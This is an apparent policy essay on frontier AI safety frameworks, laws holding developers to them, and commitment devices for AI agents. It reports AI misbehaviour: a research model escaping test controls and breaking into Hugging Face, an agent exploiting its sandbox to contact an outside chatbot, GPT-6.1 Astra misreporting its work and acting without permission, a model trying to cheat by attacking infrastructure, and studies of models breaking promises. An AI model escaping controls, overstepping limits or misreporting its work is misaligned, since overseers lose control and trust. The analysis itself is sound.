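The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it had not broken the promise in 2024. It could also count alignment research elsewhere in the company toward the promise. The case is therefore a better example of a promise that was hard to check than of a broken one. A yearly minimum, measured in hours of chip use and confirmed by an auditor, would have revealed a shortfall within twelve months. It would also have given the researchers a specific figure to cite when their managers refused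 a request.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which took effect that April, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical", meaning it could create a new kind of severe threat, also needs them during development.

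The framework also has an exit clause. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

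The reasoning is that safeguards on one model are less useful when criminals can get the same help from another. If a rival releases a free model that explains how to make a pathogen, blocking that information in OpenAI's models may hinder biologists doing legitimate work more than it hinders terrorists.

The conditions make the clause much harder to abuse than a general right to amend. An executive would cancel planned share sales less often if she had to announce each cancellation and prove that a colleague had behaved worse. But the clause still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose protection is measured from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a comparable model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than its rival. If every developer had the same clause, they could all end up just above 3.

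The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company could meet it separately while the total risk grew. The first careless release does most of the damage, so each later one seems to add little. But a second unprotected model gives attackers an alternative if the first developer fixes its safeguards or withdraws its model. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to restore its own protection if the first developer does either.

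OpenAI also judges whether it has met the conditions. A group of its senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision. Outside experts test a model if OpenAI thinks it necessary and "when available and feasible".

The standard for adequate safeguards is similarly open. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI has to be that they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, concludes that for this reason it "isn't much of a commitment". This is a little harsh, because the text does name the capabilities that trigger a decision, though it leaves the decision almost entirely to OpenAI.

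In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with new laws, and wrote there that the Preparedness Framework ["remains the foundation"](#) of its approach.

The company's posts about its Astra model in August and September 2026 still linked to the April 2025 version, although by then it had announced a rewrite.

### The first model that OpenAI rated Critical

The framework's strictest rule applies to Critical models. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

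On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached this level. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements.

OpenAI already had another reason for caution, because in July a research model had escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging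 Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

The large training run resumed on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared its safeguards good enough for release. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra that month.

Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on when Astra became Critical. If Astra became Critical on 7 August, the rule required a halt unless OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards, and a partial pause did not meet that requirement. If Astra became Critical only on 1 September, OpenAI had specified the safeguards by then, so the rule did not require a halt. The framework separately requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI expects to reach the threshold, and the August measures fit that requirement fairly well. OpenAI's choice of when to apply the label determined when its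 strictest duty began, as with Google's use of "experimental".

The 25-day gap has a reasonable explanation, since OpenAI was still testing Astra and declaring a threshold crossed on preliminary evidence could also be a mistake. It told the public about its suspicion immediately, which an organisation trying to hide the problem would not have done. But OpenAI had said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached Critical. It rated Astra under the old definition and linked to the old version, so it appears to have made the decision before finishing that update.

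The company did publish some of its evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

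These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say beforehand what results would be good enough, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have delayed the release if Astra had refused only 80% of the requests. Refusals are also only one layer of protection, alongside software that blocks dangerous answers and monitors what the model does, so no single percentage could show whether Astra was safe enough to release.

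### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

Four weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October, according to Zeff (2026) in the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

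However, the model had become worse in other ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but Zeff reports that OpenAI dropped the release and turned to making its future models safer.

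OpenAI appears to have kept a safety promise in this case. It had a finished or nearly finished model, a planned launch and an unfavourable test result, and it did not release the model. It also did not replace the tests or explain the result away, at least in public.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was easier because OpenAI already had new models to sell and expected its next ones to be more capable still. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models only the week before. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI therefore probably gave up a month or two of selling a somewhat better product, but not its place in the market.

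The faults were also commercial. A company that uses an AI agent to manage its files wants to know what the agent has changed, so customers would have had reason to complain about a model that misreported its work, even if it posed no risk of catastrophe. But a model that could help someone build a weapon might satisfy nearly every paying customer, so holding it back would be better evidence that safety had outweighed profit.

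Publicity also made releasing the model riskier, because another incident after the Hugging Face break-in could have been very damaging. Beaumont reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, when the industry was under pressure to answer for misuse of its models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. In August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company "always said" it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. Releasing a less honest model six weeks later would have visibly contradicted that statement.

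By the option-value formula, the right to abandon the promise was worth little, because OpenAI had little to gain from abandoning it. The episode is therefore a fairly weak test of what OpenAI would do if delay meant giving up a lot. The August pause is stronger evidence because it affected the company's main new model, but it lasted only weeks and covered only part of the work.

### Whether a rule or discretion stopped the release

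The written framework could have supported the decision. It requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model, and its examples include evidence that the model follows instructions and shows minimal signs of deception. If GPT-6.1 had the same hacking ability as its predecessor, failing the alignment tests would have been a good reason under the framework to refuse release.

OpenAI had also made its internal procedures stricter. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which a model must pass before employees can use it for ordinary work. In November, the company published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model now goes through three stages: isolated research, use by employees and public release. It must pass a safety review before it moves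 to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short.

But none of these sources gives the score that GPT-6.1 needed. The November account also came seven weeks after the decision, so it can't show which rules applied in September. On the day OpenAI announced the decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed that developers should have a structured safety argument before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The paper concerns training, not release, but it suggests that much of the company's stricter approach was not yet a formal rule.

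Most likely, a procedure turned up the bad results and people then used their discretion to hold the release back. The procedure required OpenAI to run the tests before release and staff with enough authority to look at the results. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra probably mattered too. OpenAI had just called that model its "most aligned model to date", largely because it stayed within the limits of its task, and that set a standard the company couldn't easily lower a month later.

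A rule that each model must be at least as good as the last would not work well on its own, because test results are partly luck. If a new model is exactly as well aligned as the old one, it has about an even chance of scoring lower on any one test. With five independent tests, the chance that it scores lower on at least one is about 97% (1 − 0.5^5), so the rule would block almost every release. OpenAI could avoid this by naming the most important tests in advance and stating how large a decline would prevent a launch. It would still need judgement for faults that no test had anticipated, but it could use that judgement only to delay a launch, not to excuse a failed test.

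OpenAI's handling of another incident that month shows the advantage of discretion, because nobody could have written a rule beforehand for the exact fault involved. According to 日本時事新聞, on 20 September an AI agent in training exploited a fault in its isolated environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

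The disadvantage of discretion is that the same managers who held back GPT-6.1 could accept a slightly worse result when a competitor has just released something better. Outsiders could check whether the standard has stayed the same by comparing the results of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the two tests that GPT-6.1 failed. If GPT-6.2 did clearly better than GPT-6.1, OpenAI fixed the problem before launching the model, but if the two scored about the same, OpenAI lowered its standard.

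## Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

When a developer missed a deadline or relaxed a safeguard it had promised, the usual penalty was bad publicity. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act add fines. Each law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to disclose material changes to it. Developers still decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough.

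California's legislators explained this choice in SB 53's opening findings, which are reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. They said the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The law therefore made this practice compulsory.

An executive's trading plan is also a rule written by the person it binds. It is optional, and following it gives her a legal defence, but it must settle the details of each sale in advance, and she may not change it while she has inside information. SB 53 requires large developers in California to have a framework, and following it gives them no immunity under other laws. The framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" its thresholds and safeguards, and the developer may amend it even the day after a bad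 test result.

### What the three texts require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them. The code's safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, which include weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control over a model.

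| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models with systemic risk that sign the code |
| Deadline for disclosing a change | 30 days, to the public | 30 days, to the public | Five business days, to the EU's AI Office |
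| Reasons required | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a dated changelog |
| Can a weakening amendment take effect at once? | Yes | Yes | Unclear just before a release, and only above a security minimum |
| Who checks compliance | The Attorney General can sue | The Attorney General can sue, and a new state office makes rules | The AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

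SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. These duties don't apply to a model trained with less computing power than the law's threshold, however capable it is.

The law also requires a transparency report by the day a developer deploys a new model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Under this definition, Google could not easily have argued in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro that everyone using its free app was there to evaluate the model.

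New York's law is nearly the same because Governor Hochul insisted on changes to the version legislators had passed. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

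The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in two important ways. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, for example to make developers send it their frameworks. California has no equivalent body. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, but the law doesn't require it to check whether developers follow their frameworks.

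The EU code specifies more of what a framework must contain. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one their model has not reached, and estimate when a future model will reach the next level. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail. They must also assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own framework, and record any departures and the reasons.

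A developer can avoid the code by not signing it, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a signatory may withdraw at any time. Withdrawing helps a developer less than cancelling a trading plan helps an executive, because the developer would still have duties under the AI Act and would have to show by some other means that it met them. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it also gives developers weaker protection than a trading plan gives an executive.

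### A security rule relaxed ten days before release

Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing any model that could help someone make a biological weapon until every copy of the model's weights requires two people's approval. The developer plans to release such a model on 11 June 2027. In late May, a check shows that 40 engineers can still copy the weights on their own, and fixing this would take three months. On 1 June, the developer deletes the two-person rule, then releases the model on schedule.

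| Date | California and New York | EU, if the developer has signed the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June: rule deleted | No duty to tell anyone yet | No duty to tell anyone yet |
| 8 June | Nothing due | AI Office must have the amended framework |
| 11 June: model released | Public transparency report due | Full report on the model due to the AI Office |
| 1 July | Amended framework and justification due in public | No fixed date for telling the public |

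In California the amendment would probably be lawful. SB 53 doesn't forbid a developer from weakening its framework or require it to wait before relying on the change. The developer must comply with its framework, but by 11 June the framework no longer contains the rule. The public might not learn of the deletion until 20 days after the release.

The Attorney General could argue that the old rule still applied on 11 June, because SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its published framework, and the published version still contained the rule. But the 30-day allowance makes more sense if a change can take effect before publication. The developer would be at greater legal risk if its transparency report claimed that the model met the framework, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about compliance, and anyone who looked up the framework on 11 June would find the old version.

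The developer might also deny that it had to announce the change. The duty covers only a "material modification", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define the term. Deleting a rule that would have stopped a release is surely material, but a developer could present a subtler change as a clarification. The law also lets developers redact details from their published frameworks to protect their cybersecurity, if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Readers could therefore learn that a security measure had changed without learning which one.

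The 30-day deadline also makes it possible to backdate an amendment, because neither state requires the developer to publish the date of the change. Suppose the developer released the model first, discovered on 20 June that it had broken the two-person rule, and then wrote an amendment and claimed to have adopted it on 1 June. That would be a lie and probably a violation, but the public documents would look the same as in the original example. Insiders could backdate gifts of shares for the same reason until the SEC shortened the reporting deadline.

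New York's law would treat the amendment much the same way. The new office could make such amendments more visible by requiring developers to submit changes as they make them. Its power to impose a waiting period is more doubtful, because the Act mentions extra reporting and publication requirements but not limits on when an amendment takes effect.

Under the EU code, the amendment would be lawful only if other safeguards made up for the loss of two-person approval. Signatories must protect their models against insiders. The code lists specific measures, such as alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and a signatory that departs from one must achieve the same objective another way. Deleting the approval rule would breach the code if nothing else stopped an engineer from stealing the weights. A developer with other strong controls could drop the rule and explain to the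 AI Office why the remaining risk was acceptable.

The timing might be a breach too. A signatory must confirm its framework, by getting every approval its own procedures require, at least two weeks before it releases a model. The code doesn't specify whether this applies to amendments. If it does, the developer would have to postpone its launch by four days, to 15 June. It would still avoid three months of security work by waiting only those four days, and even the full two weeks is much shorter than the 90 days that executives must wait.

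The public might learn less in Europe than in California, because signatories must publish a summary of their framework only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. But the AI Office would receive the unredacted framework three days before the release. The developer could delay its full report on the model by up to 15 business days if the Office believed it was acting in good faith, but it would still have to provide an interim report justifying the risk.

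### What the fines would deter

Suppose the three-month delay would cost the developer $200 million. The right to amend is then worth $200 million in California and New York, because using it costs nothing. A developer that kept the rule and knowingly broke it would still be $199 million better off after a single $1 million fine, so the fine itself is a weak deterrent. The developer might face several fines, since SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, and customers and employees might object.

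The EU's maximum fine is much larger. If the developer had a worldwide turnover of $10 billion, 3% would be $300 million, which is more than it would gain from the breach. But the fine would deter the developer only if it thought it had more than a two-in-three chance of having to pay the maximum.

The EU has only recently begun to enforce these rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models reportedly has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules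 face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of enforcement.

Regulators also depend on developers to tell them what has happened. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations. SB 53 similarly protects safety staff who report violations to the Attorney General. In the example, the person who found that 40 engineers could copy the weights would be a valuable witness if the developer lied about its reasons for the amendment.

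### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that the model had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

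OpenAI replied that this interpretation was wrong but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model. There it wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help.

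| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the extra safeguards | High cybersecurity risk | High cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy together |
| A model with only high cybersecurity risk | Breach if released without them | No breach |

Only California's Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53. To prove a breach, he would have to persuade a court either that the Midas Project's reading was correct or that the model had long-range autonomy as well. To argue the latter, he could cite OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, which describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". But a model can work for hours on a programming task without meeting the framework's standard for autonomy. OpenAI also chose that standard and ran most of the tests.

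OpenAI could also dispute that the model was high-risk. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, but it did so as a precaution, writing that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. If a court held that a precautionary label triggers every duty attached to it, developers would have a reason to wait for proof before using the label.

OpenAI published its interpretation when it released the model, so it already knew which safeguards the model had. Schelling called this way of reinterpreting a promise casuistry, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because OpenAI may have intended the narrower meaning all along. An internal document that used the narrower meaning before anyone had tested the model would support OpenAI's account.

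If the original wording covered every model with high cybersecurity risk, the clarification weakened the framework without changing its text, because fewer models then needed the safeguards. SB 53 would require OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification only if a new interpretation counts as a "material modification", which the law leaves open.

A similar argument arose in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. The general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the model OpenAI had been using internally appeared to meet the definition of Critical in the company's framework, which requires safeguards before development of such a model continues. The Midas Project's founder agreed that this was the "plain reading". SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks during development as well as at release, so whether a developer has broken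 the law can depend on when its model became Critical.

### Whether the laws reward vague frameworks

A developer that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less and to word its promises vaguely, because a careful developer that writes down exact thresholds is the easiest to prosecute. Suppose that when a developer breaks a rule, a court would find a breach 80% of the time if the rule is precise and 10% of the time if it is vague. With a $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $800,000 for breaking the precise rule and $100,000 for breaking the vague one. Non-binding goals, like those in Anthropic's Roadmap, carry almost no risk.

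This objection is serious, but the small fines in California and New York weaken it. A company with billions in revenue won't rewrite its safety policy to save $700,000, though it might to avoid a public trial. Larger fines would discourage developers from breaking their promises, but would also discourage them from making precise ones unless the law controlled what a framework had to contain.

California's list of ten topics stops a developer from leaving out a subject such as internal use, but a developer could probably satisfy it with a page of general statements on each topic. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" gives a prosecutor slightly stronger grounds to challenge such statements. The EU code controls content much more effectively because it requires measurable risk levels and specific security measures. Its forecasts would also help expose convenient amendments.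 If a developer predicted in January that it would reach a risk level in June, then dropped the safeguard for that level in May, the AI Office could see that the developer had expected the safeguard to apply.

Outside audits could deal with ambiguity earlier. An auditor who reviewed OpenAI's framework in 2025 could have asked whether high cybersecurity risk was enough to trigger the extra safeguards, and recorded the answer before any model depended on it. The RAISE Act originally required outside audits, which an expert report for California had recommended. New York dropped the requirement in the final negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU code requires outside experts to test many models, but developers do their own yearly check on whether they have followed their frameworks. Auditors would struggle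 to check compliance with a framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards, so audits work best alongside rules on what frameworks must contain.

The ban on misleading statements applies even when the framework is vague. In the two-person example, the developer has to justify its amendment publicly. Suppose it wrote that the rule had proved unnecessary, but internal messages showed that it couldn't meet the rule before the launch. The justification could then be a violation, so giving a false explanation is riskier than making the amendment.

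The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI could rely on this exemption for what it said about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it disclosed its interpretation when it released the model. The exemption doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework, so an honest misreading could still be a breach. But a court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 has no rule on whether ambiguous wording counts against the developer that wrote it.

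## Commitment devices for AI agents

Under SB 53 and the EU code, a prosecutor or regulator decides after the event whether a developer kept its promise. This is too slow for many promises AI agents make. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts for a person or company, for example by buying parts, negotiating a price or trading shares. It may make hundreds of deals a day with strangers' agents.

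If one agent pays before the other delivers, the second can keep the money without delivering, so the first will pay only if the promise to deliver is credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that whoever made it will follow through. People make promises credible with legal contracts and public announcements. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that these depend on social norms or the threat of action in the physical world, and that it isn't clear how reliably agents will respond to either. Nobody can imprison an agent, and its owner can replace it with a copy with no bad reputation.

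### Whether agents keep their promises

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on six games. The researchers told each model which move it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked for its real move. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

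The payoffs explain some of this. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $5 more to a diner than the cheap one and adds $6 to the bill, but she pays only $1.20 of that. If she promises to order the cheap dish and then orders the expensive one, she gains $3.80. In another game, each member of a team earns three times the lowest effort in the team minus twice her own effort. If everyone promises an effort of 5 and one member drops to 4, her payoff falls from 5 to 4, so she has no reason to break her promise.

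The average of 56.6% is weak evidence about how agents treat promises they make themselves, because the researchers chose the announcements, told the models to maximise their payout and set no penalty for breaking a promise. The group's second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoided the first problem by having agents make their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds, and in every round they wrote a private plan, made their announcements and then moved.

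| Model | A game with few broken promises | A game with many broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (lowest effort sets the team's reward) | 96.7% (shared restaurant bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (lowest effort sets the team's reward) | 61.9% (one player must volunteer to pay a cost) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (fishing from a lake that can collapse) | 98.6% (visiting a bar that is pleasant only when half empty) |

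Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The differences between games are more informative, because they suggest that a model's honesty in one setting is a poor predictor of its honesty in another. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the models' private plans.

Repeated play sometimes reduced promise-breaking. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round of the restaurant game and only 6% in the second, but GPT-5.2 broke more promises over time in the volunteering game. When Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies, some models treated announcements as binding and others ignored them. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

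Some broken promises hurt no one. In the restaurant game, Llama agents usually said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. This left all five better off than the GPT-5.2 agents, who all ordered the expensive dish.

Agents also break promises without being tempted. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent's setup makes impossible to keep. For example, an agent with no memory between conversations might promise to check on an order tomorrow. A penalty wouldn't help, because the agent could not have kept the promise.

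Who can release an agent from a promise also matters. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested this in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept their promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models dropped a promise when anyone told them to, which makes the promise nearly worthless if strangers can message the agent. A rule about who may release a promise, combined with a record of its current status, largely fixed the problem, though the chats were scripted and only in English.

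### Sealed plans

A cryptographic commitment lets an agent fix a plan now and reveal it later. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody has a practical way to find a different text that gives the same one.

1. The agent writes down its plan, such as "sell 500 shares on 1 March", and adds a long random number.
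2. It computes the hash of the plan and the number together, and publishes the hash.
3. After 1 March, it publishes the plan and the number.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The random number keeps the plan secret. Without it, a rival could hash every likely plan until one matched. The published hash stops the agent from changing the plan, but not from having other plans.

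An agent that wants to look good at forecasting three yes-or-no events can seal all eight possible combinations and later open only the one that came true. The date and hash of that forecast are both genuine. For *n* such events, the agent needs 2^*n* sealed forecasts to guarantee a perfect record. The SEC blocked the same trick for executives when it banned overlapping trading plans.

A single public registry could allow each agent one sealed plan per question and count unopened plans as failures, but it would also have to identify each agent's owner. Otherwise, an owner could start eight copies of an agent under different names, open all eight plans honestly and then discard the seven names with poor records.

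### Quitting after seeing the result

An agent can also refuse to open a sealed plan. Suppose agents A and B flip a coin for the last delivery slot of the day. A seals a random bit (0 or 1), B announces one, and then A opens its bit. A wins if the two match. Neither can choose its bit in response to the other's, but A knows the result before it has to open its bit. If it has lost, it can pretend to have crashed. If B then flips a coin alone to decide, A gets a second chance and wins 75% of the time.

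*An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, describes this weakness in a well-known coin-flipping method by the computer scientist Manuel Blum. If B treated every failure to open as a loss for A, anyone who controlled the network could make A lose by blocking A's message.

Revealing the result gradually over many rounds reduces the problem but can't eliminate it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that in any two-party coin flip of *r* rounds, at least one party can bias the other's result by an amount of order 1/*r*. If the parties always agree on the result when both are honest, the bias is at least:

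1/(8*r* + 2)

Bias here means how far the probability of one result moves from one half. The bias is at least 10 percentage points with one round, 1.2 with ten and 0.12 with a hundred. The cheater needs no special computing power and only has to quit at the right moment.

The proof uses the fallback result that each party would adopt at each step if the other quit. The two fallbacks are independent before the first message and identical after the last, so at some point one party's fallback must give it some information about how the other's will change. A party that wants a 0 can follow the rules until then and check its own fallback. If this is 0, it sends one more message so that the other's fallback updates, then quits. If it is 1, it quits immediately. Cleve averaged the bias over 4*r* + 1 simple strategies of this kind and showed that the average reaches the bound, so at least one of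 them must too.

For more than twenty years, the best method known had a much larger bias, of order 1/√*r*. Moran and colleagues then designed one that is close to the best possible, with a bias of at most 1/(4*r* − *c*), where *c* is a constant. Their method fixes the result in a secret, randomly chosen round. A cheat can bias the result only by quitting in that round, and so has to guess which one it is. Larger groups can flip a fair coin if most members are honest, but Cleve's limit applies again once half of them may cheat.

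### Withheld contributions in Ethereum

The same problem occurs on a large scale in Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). Participants called validators each deposit at least 32 units of Ethereum's currency. Every 12 seconds, one validator gets a turn to add a block of transactions and earn a reward. Turns are grouped into epochs of 32, and a shared random number determines who gets the turns in a later epoch.

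Each validator contributes to this number when it adds a block. eth2book's *Randomness*, a chapter in an online guide to Ethereum, explains that the contribution is the validator's digital signature on the current epoch number. Only one signature is valid, so the validator can't choose its contribution. It can only publish its block, which changes the random number, or withhold it, which leaves the number unchanged.

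The validator with the last turn in an epoch can compute the results of publishing and withholding its block before it decides which to do. If it wants an outcome that has a 10% chance in each draw, having two draws raises its chance to 19% (1 − 0.9^2). With the last two turns, it can publish both blocks, only the first, only the second or neither, which gives four results. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) shows that the last *k* turns give a choice among 2^*k* results.

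| Final turns controlled | Results to choose from | Chance of getting a 10% outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 19% |
| 2 | 4 | 34% |
| 3 | 8 | 57% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% |

In practice, this distorts the allocation of turns only slightly. A group with 10% of all deposits controls the last three turns in only one epoch in a thousand, and it gives up a reward whenever it withholds a block. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) calculates that the best strategy would raise that group's share of blocks from 10% to about 10.19%. A group with 35% of deposits could reach about 37%.

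The gain depends on what the blocks are worth. In one of the study's invented examples, five blocks in a row bring a bonus worth ten ordinary blocks. The group with 35% would then earn about 14% to 15% more by cheating. Profits from consecutive blocks are small in Ethereum today. But other programs can use the same random number, and eth2book warns that bias in it could be a bigger problem for a large lottery than for Ethereum itself.

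Withholding would matter less if validators could cheat more easily. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal notes that most signature methods designed to resist quantum computers allow more than one valid signature. With such a method, a validator could try many signatures and publish the most favorable one, like the forecaster with eight sealed plans.

### Deposits and delays

A deposit can make quitting or breaking a promise too expensive. Agents can pay it into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed conditions. For example, an agent that has agreed to sell a batch of parts for $10,000 on Friday could use one as follows:

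1. The seller's agent pays a $2,500 deposit into the contract, which records the terms and the deadline.
2. The seller's agent submits proof of delivery by Friday.
3. The contract returns the deposit if the proof is valid, and otherwise pays it to the buyer.

Suppose an AI agent promises to sell an item to one buyer for $10,000 and will lose a $2,500 deposit if it breaks the promise. If another buyer offers $12,000, the agent keeps its promise, because breaking it would bring in only $2,000 more. If the offer is $13,000, the agent comes out $500 ahead by breaking it. The deposit must therefore exceed the most the agent could gain by breaking the promise, not just the average gain.

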